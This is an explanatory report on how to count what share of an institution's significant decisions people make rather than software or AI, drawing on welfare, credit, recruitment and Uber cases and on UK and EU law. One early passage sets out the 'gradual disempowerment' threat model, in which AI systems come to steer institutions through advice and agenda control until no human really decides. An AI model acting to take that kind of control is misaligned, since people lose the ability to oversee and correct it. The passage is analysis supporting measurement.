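# Measuring how many of an institution's decisions are made by people and how many by AI: definitions, methods and audits

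## Why institutions count human decisions, and the basic ideas

Public bodies and companies increasingly let software decide cases, or let it propose outcomes that staff then approve. Some handle benefit claims, credit applications or recruitment this way. The human share of an institution's decisions is the proportion that people still make. A decision here is any outcome in a case that affects someone, including one that results from nobody acting. Estimates of the human share draw on records, audits and experiments, and they depend heavily on what the person counting accepts as a human decision.

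The practical problem usually begins when an institution gives an assurance that people make its decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, has told Parliament that "a human agent always makes final decisions" where it uses AI on claims. An outsider who reads this wants to know whether it is true, and of how many decisions. The department's other statements make that harder to work out. A spokesperson told the magazine Big Issue that a caseworker always makes the decision to award a benefit, and on another occasion that a member of staff always has the final say on fraud or error. In January 2026 a junior minister, Andrew Western, wrote in DWP's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, that the department uses automated decision-making "in some areas" but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to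 its services. The next month, Western added in DWP's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department tells claimants when an automated decision may have been made in their case and how to ask for a person to review it.

These statements can all be true, because awarding a benefit is a different decision from suspending a payment, and a program that applies fixed rules can decide a case without being AI. But the assurances are about kinds of decision, so nobody could use them to work out what share of the department's decisions a person made last month.

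### Who asks, and why

Data protection regulators ask whether a person or a system made a decision because the law often treats a decision differently when no person had a meaningful part in it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision can be automated even if a person takes the last step. Institutions that use software to advise their staff tend to believe otherwise. The supervisor recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the institution should presume that the system is operating on its own. Its follow-up for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), suggests indicators to measure, including the frequency of overrides, meaning final decisions by a person that depart from the system's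 recommendation. The checklist is for self-assessment, so outsiders may never see the results.

Courts take up the question when someone challenges a particular scheme. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 and relied on an automated system to vet applicants. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to the High Court, which held the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the appeal was still waiting for a hearing. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the case in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

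Knowing whether a person or a machine made a decision helps the people affected know what to challenge. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, identified secrecy about algorithms as one reason it is hard to understand how wrong benefit decisions come about. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, an authority's failure to make clear whether it automated a decision may itself be grounds for a challenge in British welfare law.

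In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that, over the longer term, people could lose their influence over economies, states and culture without any AI system seizing power. In their view, large institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Perhaps more importantly, institutions also need human labour and thought to function, which limits how far they can drift from what people want. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply weakens that dependence and also makes deliberate steering harder. Meanwhile, a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind competitors that delegate more to AI. Each manager therefore has a sound reason to delegate a little more, and people can lose influence without anyone intending it.

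Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that each delegation to AI may make sense, but thousands or millions of them can still add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

If people lose influence in small steps, no single step will reveal the loss, so somebody has to track the total. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose, among other indicators, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems "primarily" make. They offer no test for "primarily", but the count depends on how that word is interpreted. In the future government they describe, politicians still ostensibly decide, but they look to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Someone who counted only the politicians' votes would record every decision as human.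 Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking such an erosion.

The hypothesis is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. This disagreement seems a reason to measure the human share of decisions. If that share held steady for years in some class of decisions while AI improved, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for that class. A falling share would fit the hypothesis without proving it, since people can hand over routine cases and keep the decisions they care about.

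The demand has also become political. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20. His immediate concern was AI that could build its own successors, rather than routine decisions such as benefits claims. Yet the first of his four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and an ordinary office that relies on software has to be able to do the same.

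### The four stages of a decision

Engineers who study automation divide a decision into stages, whereas saying "the computer decided" or "a person decided" treats it as one event. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. These roughly match how psychologists describe a person perceiving a situation, making sense of it, deciding and responding.

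In a benefits claim, gathering means collecting the claimant's payslips, bank records and declared income. Analysis might mean comparing these with the rules, or estimating how likely the claimant is to have left something out. The choice is whether to approve the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence. Finally, a person or a system releases the payment or sends the refusal letter.

An institution can automate each stage of a decision to a different degree. Suppose one office uses software to fetch the records and send the letters, while a caseworker reads the file and decides. A second office uses software to fetch the records and turn them into a risk score, which its caseworker uses to decide. Both offices can truthfully report that a person decided. In the second office, though, software did the analysis behind the decision, and the caseworker may never see a payslip that would have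 changed her mind. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. In this example, the second caseworker's job has changed from reading files to working from scores.

The early stages also allow what RAND's researchers call agenda control, which means influencing an outcome by choosing which options or cases reach the person who decides. Boudreaux considers it the subtlest way for people to lose their say, because they do not know about the options the system left out. A count that covers only the final choice would not include this influence.

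### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role in relation to the system. The best-known definitions come from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three groups. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI apply the first two terms to AI systems generally and add "human in command", which means that people have the power to decide whether and how to use a system.

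A caseworker who must approve each refusal of a claim before it takes effect is in the loop. If refusals go out automatically at midnight unless a supervisor stops them, the supervisor is on the loop. If they go out automatically and nobody can stop them first, nobody is in or on the loop. Claimants' right to request a human review afterwards changes this only for those who use it.

These positions differ by degree. Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-point scale that Sheridan developed earlier with William Verplank. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. If the person does nothing, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5. That is the only difference between those two levels, and it may be the one that matters most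 for an overworked reviewer.

A person in the loop also may not have any influence on the decision. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is practically absent. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer cited by the organisation, favours such weapons but agrees that an operator who rubber-stamps an attack (approves the system's output without considering whether it is right) provides no effective oversight.

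The EDPS describes a civilian example from Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally in the loop because they had the authority to change the category. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

### Automation bias

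Even a reviewer with time and authority may accept a system's output with too little checking, a tendency called automation bias. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The social scientist Ben Wagner has called this arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

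Frequent agreement is, by itself, weak evidence of bias. A careful officer who checks every rating will also agree most of the time if the ratings are mostly right. An investigator needs cases in which the system is known to be wrong to distinguish that officer from one who accepts ratings without checking. A 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS also describes, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them incorrect. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced ones were affected.

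### Who signed, who judged and who must answer

Much of the confusion about human decisions comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is who signed the decision, meaning which person, if any, formally took the last step. The second is whose judgment produced the outcome. The third is who must answer for it to the claimant, a court or Parliament.

When a benefit claim is refused, a caseworker may have signed the refusal, a program may have worked out that the claimant's income was too high, and a minister who never saw the file may have to answer for it in Parliament. People would say "the department refused the claim" even if software had done all the work, so the phrase doesn't help count the decisions made by people.

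Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, used software to compare the income people had reported to the benefits agency with tax office data. Discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. A count of employees' sign-offs would have credited people with judgments they did not make. It is also not obvious that the employee who passed on a notice, rather than the managers who set the targets, should answer for it.

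A figure for the human share of decisions can therefore mean at least two things, depending on whether it counts decisions people signed or decisions people made themselves. Accountability can't be measured as a share, but evidence about who signed a decision and who made the judgment is relevant to working out who is accountable.

### An invented benefits office

The running example is an invented benefits office, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The office makes 10,000 decisions a month, each an approval or a refusal.

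Software closes 6,000 of the cases alone, approving 5,800 and refusing 200. The other 4,000 go to caseworkers, who see the software's recommendation before they decide. It recommends refusal in 1,000 of these cases and approval in 3,000. The caseworkers override it 120 times, approving 80 claims it recommended refusing and refusing 40 it recommended approving.

| Invented office, one month | Approvals | Refusals | Total |
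|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software closes the case alone | 5,800 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Software's recommendations to caseworkers | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Caseworkers' final decisions on those cases | 3,040 | 960 | 4,000 |
| All final decisions | 8,840 | 1,160 | 10,000 |

The office's records are complete and nobody has falsified them. They show who closed each case and where the caseworker departed from the recommendation. They don't show how caseworkers reached their decisions in the 3,880 cases where they agreed with the software. Some may have read the whole file and reached the same view independently, and others may have clicked "accept" within seconds. The records alone therefore don't establish what share of the 10,000 decisions people made.

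## Choosing the unit: what is one decision, and which decisions matter

The invented office's count of 10,000 decisions a month depends on three choices. The table treats each claim as one decision, places that decision at the approval or refusal, and includes every outcome. On that basis, caseworkers signed 4,000 of the 10,000 decisions, or 40%. The denominator of any such share depends on what somebody chose to count. Other choices put the same office's share at 20% or 100%, without any change in anyone's work.

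### What one decision is

The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that hardly any decision in an organisation belongs to one person. He treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises about facts and values, which many people supply. Suppose the invented office refuses a claim because the claimant's income is too high. Parliament set the income limit, a policy team defined income, an employer provided the payslip and software calculated the monthly average, so the caseworker who signs the refusal may add only the conclusion.

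Simon's account probably describes office work more accurately than "the caseworker decided", but premises are a poor unit for counting. "The claimant earned too much" could count as one premise or several, depending on how finely it is divided, so an institution could raise its human share just by dividing the human contributions more finely than the software's. The account is more useful for describing what people contributed to an outcome, once the outcomes to count have been chosen.

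Courts have needed a firmer definition of a decision, because people's rights can depend on whether one exists. The leading Australian example is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court case. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 and described that sum as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

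All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the expectation that a decision involves human mental processes might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Kerr would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision.

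If we counted decisions by the majority's test, the 6,000 claims that the invented office's software closes alone would not count, because software has no mental process of the kind the judges meant. At most 4,000 decisions would remain, all of them human, so the human share would be 100%. It would still be 100% if software took over every case but one, which makes the measure useless for tracking automation. This is not a criticism of the ruling, since the judges had to settle whether the tax office had exercised one particular statutory power, and the majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue. But anyone counting decisions needs a test closer to Kerr's, which looks at the outcome rather than the mental process.

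Britain's data protection regulator also defines "decision" broadly. Draft guidance published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Both people and software can produce such outcomes. The wording could still change. In an August briefing, *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer and a statutory code in 2027. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

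### Where a decision begins and ends

A single case can produce several outcomes in sequence, and a court ruling about credit scores shows why it matters which one counts as the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a loan and passes them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

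In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and banks generally lack the information to do so.

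Suppose that a bank employee signs 1,000 loan refusals in a year, nearly all of them after a scoring company gave the applicant a low score. Someone counting decisions at the bank would find 1,000, all with a human signature, while someone counting at the scoring company would find 1,000 with none. Adding the two counts gives 2,000 decisions and a human share of 50%, which is the least helpful figure because it counts each refusal twice.

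The ruling also makes counting harder because whether a score is a decision depends on how lenders generally use it, so nobody can classify a single case on its own. The same score could be a decision at a bank that generally follows such scores and only information at one that doesn't. In the invented office, caseworkers followed 920 of the software's 1,000 recommendations to refuse. The judges named no percentage, so it is unclear whether 92% would be enough for the recommendations to count as decisions.

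It seems best to count one decision for each outcome that reaches the person affected, and to record with it any earlier score or recommendation that may have determined the outcome. The denominator then stays the same even when people disagree about whether a person or an AI made the decision. An AI agent that takes fifty steps to close one claim also adds only one decision to the total.

### Outcomes that nobody considered

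Some people receive an outcome without anyone at the institution looking at their case, most obviously in recruitment. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer's system may reject anyone who scores below a set threshold before a recruiter can review the application.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and invites ten people to interview. The human share of these decisions is 5%, because a person considered only 50 of the 1,000 cases. The recruiter decided every application she read, so counting only those would give a human share of 100%. But that would leave out the 950 applicants whose applications she never read, and losing the chance of a job affects them as much as the 40 she turned down herself.

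It makes little difference if the employer sets no threshold and the recruiter stops reading after 50 applications. She decides how many to read, but the ranking determines which 950 go unread, and she makes no decision about any of those applicants.

Employers may not notice that they are leaving these cases out. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* drew on evidence gathered from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to Arnold & Porter, several were not aware of this or did not acknowledge it. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't be turned into a percentage of British employers. But it suggests that an employer's own account of who decides is a poor basis for the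 denominator.

Triage is harder to classify, because a system that sorts claims into a fast queue and a slow one neither grants nor refuses anything, yet a claimant who waits two months for rent money may lose a home. A sensible compromise is to count sorting as a separate decision only where the delay itself does serious harm. The invented office's software sorts all 10,000 claims when it closes 6,000 and passes 4,000 to caseworkers. If every sorting counted as a decision, the office would have 20,000 decisions and the share signed by a person would drop from 40% to 20%, although its work would be the same. Under the compromise, if 500 of the 4,000 claims went into a queue with such a harmful delay, the office would have 10,500 decisions and a share of 38%.

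Defaults create the opposite risk, that a count will miss decisions nobody expressly made. The judges in *Pintarich* discussed an earlier Australian case in which two organisations applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council granted one application and made no express decision on the other. A court held that by granting the first, the council had also refused the second, even without considering that refusal.

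That reasoning needs a limit, or an office would be deciding every day not to stop each payment it makes. Inaction should count only when something was due, such as an answer to an application, a scheduled review or a deadline. Suppose the invented office's system also closes 300 claims a month because the claimants missed a deadline for sending evidence, and labels them "lapsed", so they aren't counted among the 10,000. Adding them lowers the overall share only slightly, to 39%, but the share changes much more among people who asked for money and didn't get it. Caseworkers signed 83% of the recorded refusals (960 of 1,160), but the figure falls to 66% (960 of 1,460) when the lapsed claims are included.

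### When one rule settles many cases

Software that closes cases alone often applies rules that people wrote, so one could argue that the results are human decisions. In a 2002 article, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples of systems processing cases that officials had once judged individually. They argued that discretion had moved from caseworkers to the people who designed the systems. On their account, people still exercised judgment, but fewer of them did, and they did so earlier and without meeting the students or drivers concerned.

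Suppose one manager wrote the rule that the invented office's software uses to close its 6,000 cases. There are at least three ways to count that rule.

| Treatment of the 6,000 automatic outcomes | Decisions | Credited to people | Human share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each case counts and the software gets the credit | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Each case counts and the manager gets the credit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
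| The rule counts once, as the manager's decision | 4,001 | 4,001 | 100% |

If the rule settled a million cases instead of 6,000, the share in the top row would fall to 0.4%, and the other two would stay at 100%.

There is a case for crediting the manager, because somebody who sets an income limit knows which incomes will lead to a refusal and has in a sense refused those claims in advance. The case is much weaker for somebody who trains a model on past claims, because they usually can't say beforehand which claimants it will turn down. The ICO makes roughly the same distinction. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the ICO regards the decision as the business's own. But it regards a lettings platform's system as making a decision about a person when the system analyses their letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to decide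 whether they may rent. The ICO adds that designing or building such a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before anyone's case comes up.

But few rules are as simple as a list of cards. Applying an income limit, for example, can require working out the income of a claimant with two jobs and irregular hours, and the software's method of doing so may decide the claim. Institutions that want a high human share would also have a strong reason to describe their software as merely applying rules. It is safer to count each application, credit the automatic outcomes to the software, and publish a separate list of the rules, with the name of whoever approved each one and the number of cases it settled. That list would show the shift Bovens and Zouridis described, which a single percentage from any row of the table would hide.

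### Which decisions are significant

No institution can usefully count everything its software does to people, so this report uses the threshold from the law on automated decisions. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or an effect of similar weight. The ICO's examples of legal effects include granting or refusing a benefit or a visa, calculating how much tax somebody owes, and issuing a fine. For effects of similar weight, the ICO tells organisations to consider the impact on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices.

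The threshold excludes many decisions. A video service that recommends films makes a decision about each viewer without meaningful human involvement, but the ICO thinks the effect is not typically significant. A bank's automatic freeze on an account because of suspected fraud can have a significant effect, since it affects the customer's finances and may have other consequences.

Many decisions fall between these, partly because the same decision can matter a great deal to one person and very little to another. A two-day delay in a payment, for example, is a nuisance to someone with savings but an emergency for someone who has none. The ICO advises organisations that can't confidently separate the two groups to apply the legal safeguards to everybody. The equivalent for counting is to include the whole class of decisions. This makes the denominator larger than it strictly should be, but it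 avoids letting the institution guess which of its customers are vulnerable.

Whoever does the counting should also fix the threshold before seeing the results. An office that counted only refusals, on the grounds that approvals harm nobody, could report that people signed 83% of its significant decisions instead of 40%. But an approval can be for too little money, and the ICO lists both approving and refusing a benefit as legal effects. All of the invented office's approvals and refusals therefore pass the test, and its denominator stays at 10,000. The question of whether some decisions should weigh more than others arises only when somebody combines the counts.

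### Listing an institution's decisions

After choosing a unit and a threshold, researchers still have to find the decisions. The most ambitious attempt to do this for a whole government is *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, by Straub, Hashem and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They tried to count the transactions between the public and the UK's central government. They could find no official public list of services, so they started from one that civil servants maintain informally and arrived at 377 services from 57 organisations.

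They then needed to know how often people used each service. The government had published these figures only until 2017, and many services had changed or appeared since, so the researchers could match just 118 of the 377 to a recorded volume. For the rest, they used a model to estimate the volume from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. Because the busiest services mostly had recorded figures, the model supplies only 99 million of the estimated 965 million transactions a year.

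The total shows why significance matters. A single service, which lets anyone check whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million transactions, and many of those checks come from automatic number plate cameras and insurers. If each check counted as a decision, a human share for the British government would mostly measure how often cameras look up cars. The researchers therefore picked out by hand the 201 services that require an official decision, usually one that changes a government record. These handle about 143 million transactions a year, or 15% of the total.

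That figure could serve as a denominator for one part of government, but it doesn't provide a numerator. Straub and colleagues classed 84% of the 143 million transactions as highly automatable because at least three-quarters of the tasks involved are routine. They say they did not measure how much is already automated, so the 84% and the remaining 16% are not the current shares handled by software and people.

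The mapping also leaves out most of the state. It covers no councils, police or health services, and it counts the transactions that start a service but not those that keep it going. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year but no transactions for the almost 1.4 million existing claims. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in significant decisions, because taking away a benefit that someone already lives on can do more damage than refusing a new claim. The researchers believe a full count for the whole government would be at least tens of billions of transactions.

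Another approach is to list software rather than decisions. Since 2024, British central government departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, or that deal directly with the public. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that the register of these tools held more than 100 systems by November 2025, including some that score the risk of fraud in Universal Credit claims and others that prioritise tax investigations. An auditor can use such a register to decide where to look. But one tool may affect a dozen cases a year and another a million, so the number of entries does not measure the share of decisions the tools affect.

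Figures from the financial sector have the same limitation. The ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% could include a high-volume system that handles more cases than all the others put together, so the survey doesn't show that people still make nearly all the decisions.

Registers and surveys also depend on how institutions describe their own software. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead, and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. But the ICO also found that many employers that automate recruitment are likely making solely automated decisions, and that several of them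 don't realise it or won't admit it, so some businesses outside the 1% probably use automated decision-making too.

An inventory is therefore more reliable if it begins with what happens to people, such as letters, payments that start or stop, closed accounts, and applications that never get an answer. The auditor can then trace each kind of outcome back to the software and staff behind it, and compare the result with the institution's own list of systems. In Pintarich's case, the officer noted that the tax office was still considering the interest, so an auditor would have found the decision by starting with the letters but not by starting with the case notes.

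## Choosing the test: when a decision counts as human

Once an institution has listed its significant decisions, someone has to determine which of them people made. At least four tests are possible. The weakest counts a decision as human if a person signed it. The other three require that a person could have changed the outcome, that a person considered the case, or that the outcome depended on a person's judgment. The table shows the result of each test for variations on the invented benefits office.

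| What happens to a claim in the invented office | A person signed | A person could have changed it | A person considered it | It depended on a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses it overnight, and a supervisor who could have stopped the refusal never opens the file | No | Yes | No | No |
| A caseworker signs, unread, a refusal that her screen won't let her alter | Yes | No | No | No |
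| A caseworker who is free to override clicks "accept" within seconds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A caseworker reads the file and thinks the software is wrong, but accepts because her manager discourages overrides | Yes | On paper | Yes | No |
| A caseworker reads the file and agrees, but would have overridden the software if she had disagreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A caseworker reads the file and overrides the software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

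Counting signatures is attractive mainly because they are easy to count and hard to dispute. A signature also gives the claimant a named person to complain about. But an institution can raise its share of "human" decisions by adding a button for somebody to press, and Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how little judgment a sign-off may involve.

Counting a decision as human if a person could have changed the outcome comes closer to the reason for involving a person, since an employee who can't alter a refusal is only passing it on. Yet this test can classify even more decisions as human than counting signatures does. Suppose the invented office gave a supervisor two hours each night to stop any of the 6,000 decisions that its software makes alone. A person could then have changed all 10,000 outcomes, so the human share would rise from 40% to 100% even if nobody read any additional files.

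The consideration test requires that a person looked at the case, which is probably what most claimants assume when they hear that a person decided it. Its weakness is that people can look at a case more or less closely. One caseworker may read every payslip while another reads the software's summary of them, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line. The test also counts a decision as human when the caseworker reaches her own view and then abandons it under pressure.

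The strictest test excludes the caseworker, because the outcome would have been the same whatever she thought. This test seems to best match the worry that people are losing influence over institutions. But applying it requires knowing what would have happened if she had judged differently, and no file records that. The invented office's 120 overrides show only that at least 1.2% of its decisions pass the test. That minimum would fall if the software became more accurate, because careful caseworkers would have less to correct.

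### "Solely automated" in European law

European data protection law began with wording that looks like a weak test. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, an older guide to the same wording, explains that a solely automated decision must have no human involvement. On a literal reading, one click by an employee would take a decision outside the article.

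The Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's national data protection authorities, warned in guidelines revised in February 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must oversee it and consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any real influence on the result, but not if the employee treats the output as a recommendation and weighs other factors too.

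The ICO applied this to whole teams of reviewers. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says the regulator warned that the law may treat reviewers' decisions as solely automated if they routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. On that view, the caseworker who reads the file but gives in to her manager has not had a meaningful part in the decision.

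This puts the burden of proof on the institution, which is reasonable for a regulator protecting people's rights. For measuring the human share, though, it would be more accurate to report the unproven cases separately than to count them as automated, because a missing record of review doesn't prove that no review took place.

### What Uber could not show

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what proof of human review has to contain. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases before the deactivations, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

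The appeal judges held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. The company had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, or shown that they spoke to the drivers before deciding. The employees may have studied each case carefully, but without evidence of that, the court treated the account deactivations as automated, whereas a count of sign-offs would have attributed them to people.

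A second case concerned decisions in which, according to the regulator, no person took part. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began after a human rights association took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. The AP handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

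The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while locked out. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), which describes the two regulators' cooperation on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

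Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to challenge suspensions. Uber considered the fine disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected; it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review, and it denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final decision.

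The appeal may settle the factual part of the dispute, but another part concerns timing. Even on Uber's account, a system could suspend a driver for suspected fraud before any person had looked at the case. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, objected to this. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes her as saying, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

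Suppose a system suspends a driver on Monday and an employee, after a proper review, makes the removal permanent on Friday. Both outcomes reached the driver and cost him income, so they should count as two decisions, one automated and one human. Counting only permanent removals would give a human share of 100%. Uber's figure of 126 likewise covers deactivations for low ratings, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost work to a temporary suspension.

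### The UK definition since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR's wording after it left the EU but has since replaced it. The new Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive.

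The same reform replaced the old article, which banned most automated decisions, with new ones that allow them subject to safeguards. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Whether a person was meaningfully involved now mainly determines whether the organisation owes these safeguards, so a low human share is no longer by itself a sign that a British organisation is breaking the law.

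In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO gives a non-exhaustive list of what it expects of a human reviewer. She should review the decision while her review can still affect the outcome, and should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. She also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take into account the data behind the decision. The ICO expects organisations to apply the list to every decision about a person and to record what the reviewer did.

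Occasional checks therefore don't make a whole process human. If a supervisor in the invented office properly reviewed 300 of the 6,000 automatic outcomes before they took effect, those 300 could count as human decisions, and the office's human share could rise from 40% to at most 43%. The other 5,700 would still be solely automated, even though any of them might have been picked for checking.

A review that happens only when somebody complains doesn't make the original decision a human one either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO classes these decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, also treat the decision and its later review separately. Police can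 withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation if a person meaningfully reconsiders the automated decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, but the original decision still counts as automated.

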